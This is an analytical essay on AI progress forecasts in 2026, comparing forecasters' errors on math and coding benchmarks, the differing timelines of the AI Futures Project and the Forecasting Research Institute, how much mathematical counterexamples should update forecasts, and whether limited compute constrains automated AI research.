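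He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems with automatically checkable answers, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. His forecast was more optimistic than most, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Some forecasts were accurate. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median prediction for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, by 20 percentage points.

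### Were forecasters too slow about everything?

Todd gives several reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the faster trend and the older one. He also overlooked how steady doubling affects a benchmark score: a model that has gone from 2% to 4% may later jump from 10% to 20%, where he would have expected 12%. Both mistakes would lead a forecaster to underestimate progress in almost any ability. Todd predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 53% a year earlier.

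Todd also mistakenly expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Of his mistakes, this one is the most relevant to AI research, because a similar gap might separate models that pass tests from models that make discoveries. The gap closed quickly in mathematics, but people and programs can check mathematical answers. Models in the TASTE experiment were still poor at judging research proposals.

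Forecasters did better on some questions that weren't about AI's abilities. Most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026. At least one well-known forecast, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred. It described AI taking over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on its quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%.

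So forecasts that put progress in mathematics too late are a reason to move other dates earlier only if the same mistake affected those dates. Forecasters should also count that mistake only once. Someone who has already moved every date earlier because AI progress sped up in 2025 shouldn't do so again on learning that the speed-up included mathematics.

### 2027 or 2050?

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a Superhuman AI Researcher as, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. All of the forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will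 beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives median dates more than 20 years later, but for a different milestone. The milestone is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much as human labour. If most of the institute's panel comes to agree before 2100 that such a system exists, the median expert expects that agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

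Those dates assume that it happens this century, so they make the panel sound more confident than it was. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it happens this century. If it does, the chance that it comes by 2039 is 25%. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance by 2039, and the same calculation gives about 40% by 2050.

A company might be able to replace its researchers years before AI can do every other office job at an acceptable cost, so someone could consistently accept 2027 for the first milestone and 2050 for the second. The panel's 20% by 2039 is much harder to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's 35–65% before 2028, because the Project's milestone, beating top experts at virtually everything, requires even more skill.

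Neither forecast rests on the mathematical results. The institute's panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters could not have used them, because its survey closed on 11 May, nine days before OpenAI announced the unit distance result. The institute's summary cites no mathematical result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* includes a Millennium Prize problem as something to predict.

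The AI Futures Project had seen the results, but its biggest single piece of evidence was METR's report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the pace had doubled and that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and his colleagues convert those estimates into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, which is close to 2 raised to the power 0.8. In the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

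Their post lists six ways to turn such figures into a date, which give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. One extrapolates the recent growth in models' research taste, meaning their skill at choosing what to try. Another extrapolates the share of Anthropic's work that AI does. None uses a mathematical result as an input, though mathematics may enter indirectly through an index that combines many benchmarks.

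The counterexamples had little effect on the project's previous update. AI had already refuted the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures and proved the cycle double cover conjecture when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, on 16 August, that their forecast dates had become only slightly earlier. They relied on the length of programming tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue.

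METR's report deserved more weight than the mathematical results because it measured progress in AI development. But Lorica notes that much of its evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, so the mathematical results should still carry some weight.

Other writers on timelines have given mathematics some attention. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists OpenAI's unit distance announcement among its sources, under commentary from AI companies. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects breakthroughs in AI research too, and thinks a similar burst in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to it.

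### From 20% to 27%, or to 60%

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a system can carry out a long research project unaided. Then its developer publicises a counterexample it has found to a famous conjecture. The forecaster thinks this had a 90% chance of happening if the system has that ability and a 60% chance if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1.5:4, or a probability of about 27%.

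Suppose instead that outsiders choose the problems and set a target in advance, and the system meets the target without guidance. The forecaster gives this a 60% chance if the system has the ability and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The ratio is 6, so the odds become 6 to 4 and the probability rises from 20% to 60%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much the update depends on the kind of success.

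| Starting probability | After a publicised counterexample (ratio 1.5) | After success on the fixed set (ratio 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 24% |
| 20% | 27% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 86% |

The fixed set is harder than producing a publicised counterexample, even for a capable system, which fails the set 40% of the time. Passing it is still better evidence of capability, because an incapable system's chance of success falls much further, from 60% for a publicised counterexample to 10% for the fixed set. The first figure can be as high as 60% simply because the developer tries many conjectures and announces only the successes.

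The forecaster who starts at 20% should also have given the publicised counterexample a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 66%. An event this likely can't raise a forecast by much. Its absence would have been more informative, lowering the forecast to about 6%. Failure on the fixed set would have lowered it to 10%.

Each further counterexample probably adds less evidence than the first one or two. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 five times would take the forecaster from 20% to about 65%, but this assumes that every success is as surprising as the first to someone who thinks the system lacks research ability. After one or two, that person will probably conclude that the system is very good at finding counterexamples and expect it to find more, so the later ratios are close to 1. A different kind of success, such as the proof of local smoothing, adds more evidence than another counterexample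 would.

A result has a high ratio if a system without research ability would probably have failed to produce it. Choosing the problems in advance helps because the developer can't leave out the failures. A neutral prompt and an unedited answer keep a person from supplying judgement the system lacks. Projects that require many interdependent choices and offer no quick score along the way also help, because fast search can't easily replace deciding what to pursue.

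The results of 2026 have some but not all of these features. OpenAI's unit distance prompt was neutral and nobody guided the model, but the company chose which success to announce. Adamczewski's conjectures about integer sequences were a fixed set with reliable checking, but many had received little attention and none required a long project. OpenAI's agents did the mathematics for Navier–Stokes, but the company's staff decided where to concentrate the effort. Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* describes FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of unsolved research problems. A success on that set would come closer to having all of these features if the system worked alone and Epoch AI counted every attempt.

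Even then, a forecast of automated AI research should move less than a forecast of research ability in mathematics. Suppose the long project in the example is mathematical, and a system able to complete it has a 50% chance of being able to do the same in AI research, while a system that can't has a 5% chance. The forecaster then starts with a 14% probability that the system can do AI research (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5%). The publicised counterexample raises this to about 17%, and success on the fixed set raises it to 32%.

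### Can skill replace experiments?

AI research might remain slow even if machines become excellent at it, because testing a new training method usually means training a model. If a company's chips are already busy, any additional ideas will have to wait to be tested.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, expresses this with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

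software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. Ten times as much labour on the same chips makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, and making it ten times as fast would take about 66 times as much labour. The formula sets no limit on how much extra labour can speed up progress, so it is a mild version of the objection. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a stricter model in which progress in algorithms depends on investment in computing power. That model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving itself faster and faster without more hardware.

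Karthik Tadepalli applies the objection to the evidence behind the November forecasts. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument concerns the computing power used for research, including experiments that never become a product. He argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more chips as well. Counting those chips separately cuts AI's share of the acceleration from about 80% to less than half. By the same arithmetic, half of a doubling is a speed-up of about 1.4 times, compared with the 1.7 that Lifland and his colleagues used. If Tadepalli is right, their dates should be somewhat later, though he infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives.

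The usual reply is that better algorithms, more than bigger computers, have driven recent progress. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 3 × 10²⁴ two years later. The estimate is uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier figure of about threefold a year for 2012–2023, and estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year from its own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025.

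Some of the best evidence for this reply comes from Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who writes that progress in algorithms has accounted for most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. He also writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. But the forum user Vladimir_Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the largest models, including the Fable series, may have used more.

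Models have also improved a great deal with almost no change in pretraining loss. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 using figures from Kaplan's post. Their losses were 0.904 and 0.902, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of general ability and o3 scored 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

But Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The two statements are compatible because better algorithms have reduced the need for enormous training runs, but researchers found those algorithms by running experiments. The figures on training therefore rebut the claim that progress requires ever larger models, but only partly rebut the claim that it requires many experiments.

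Better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips. If training a model of a given ability takes one-sixth of the computation, the company can run six times as many experiments on such models. But some improvements show their value only in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a design saves 10% of the effort in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times as large four times as efficient. Small experiments could miss such a design. Davidson agrees that this counts against an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, but he thinks the effect is small, given how often companies probably measure their progress.

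Estimates of what would happen if companies ran fewer experiments give a rough idea of how much limited computing power matters. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a company that uses 64% of its computing power to research more capable models, and estimates that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In Greenblatt's formula, the same cut with labour unchanged roughly halves the pace of software progress. In both calculations, having less computing power slows automated research considerably but doesn't prevent it.

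Counterexamples are evidence only about the labour in that formula, because testing one doesn't require training a new model. Even if the same skill carried over completely and gave a company ten times as much research labour, under the formula its research would go at most 3.5 times as fast on the same chips. Mathematics could ease this limit directly by reducing the compute needed for training, as AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication kernel did by about 1%, but the unit distance and Jacobian counterexamples don't do that.
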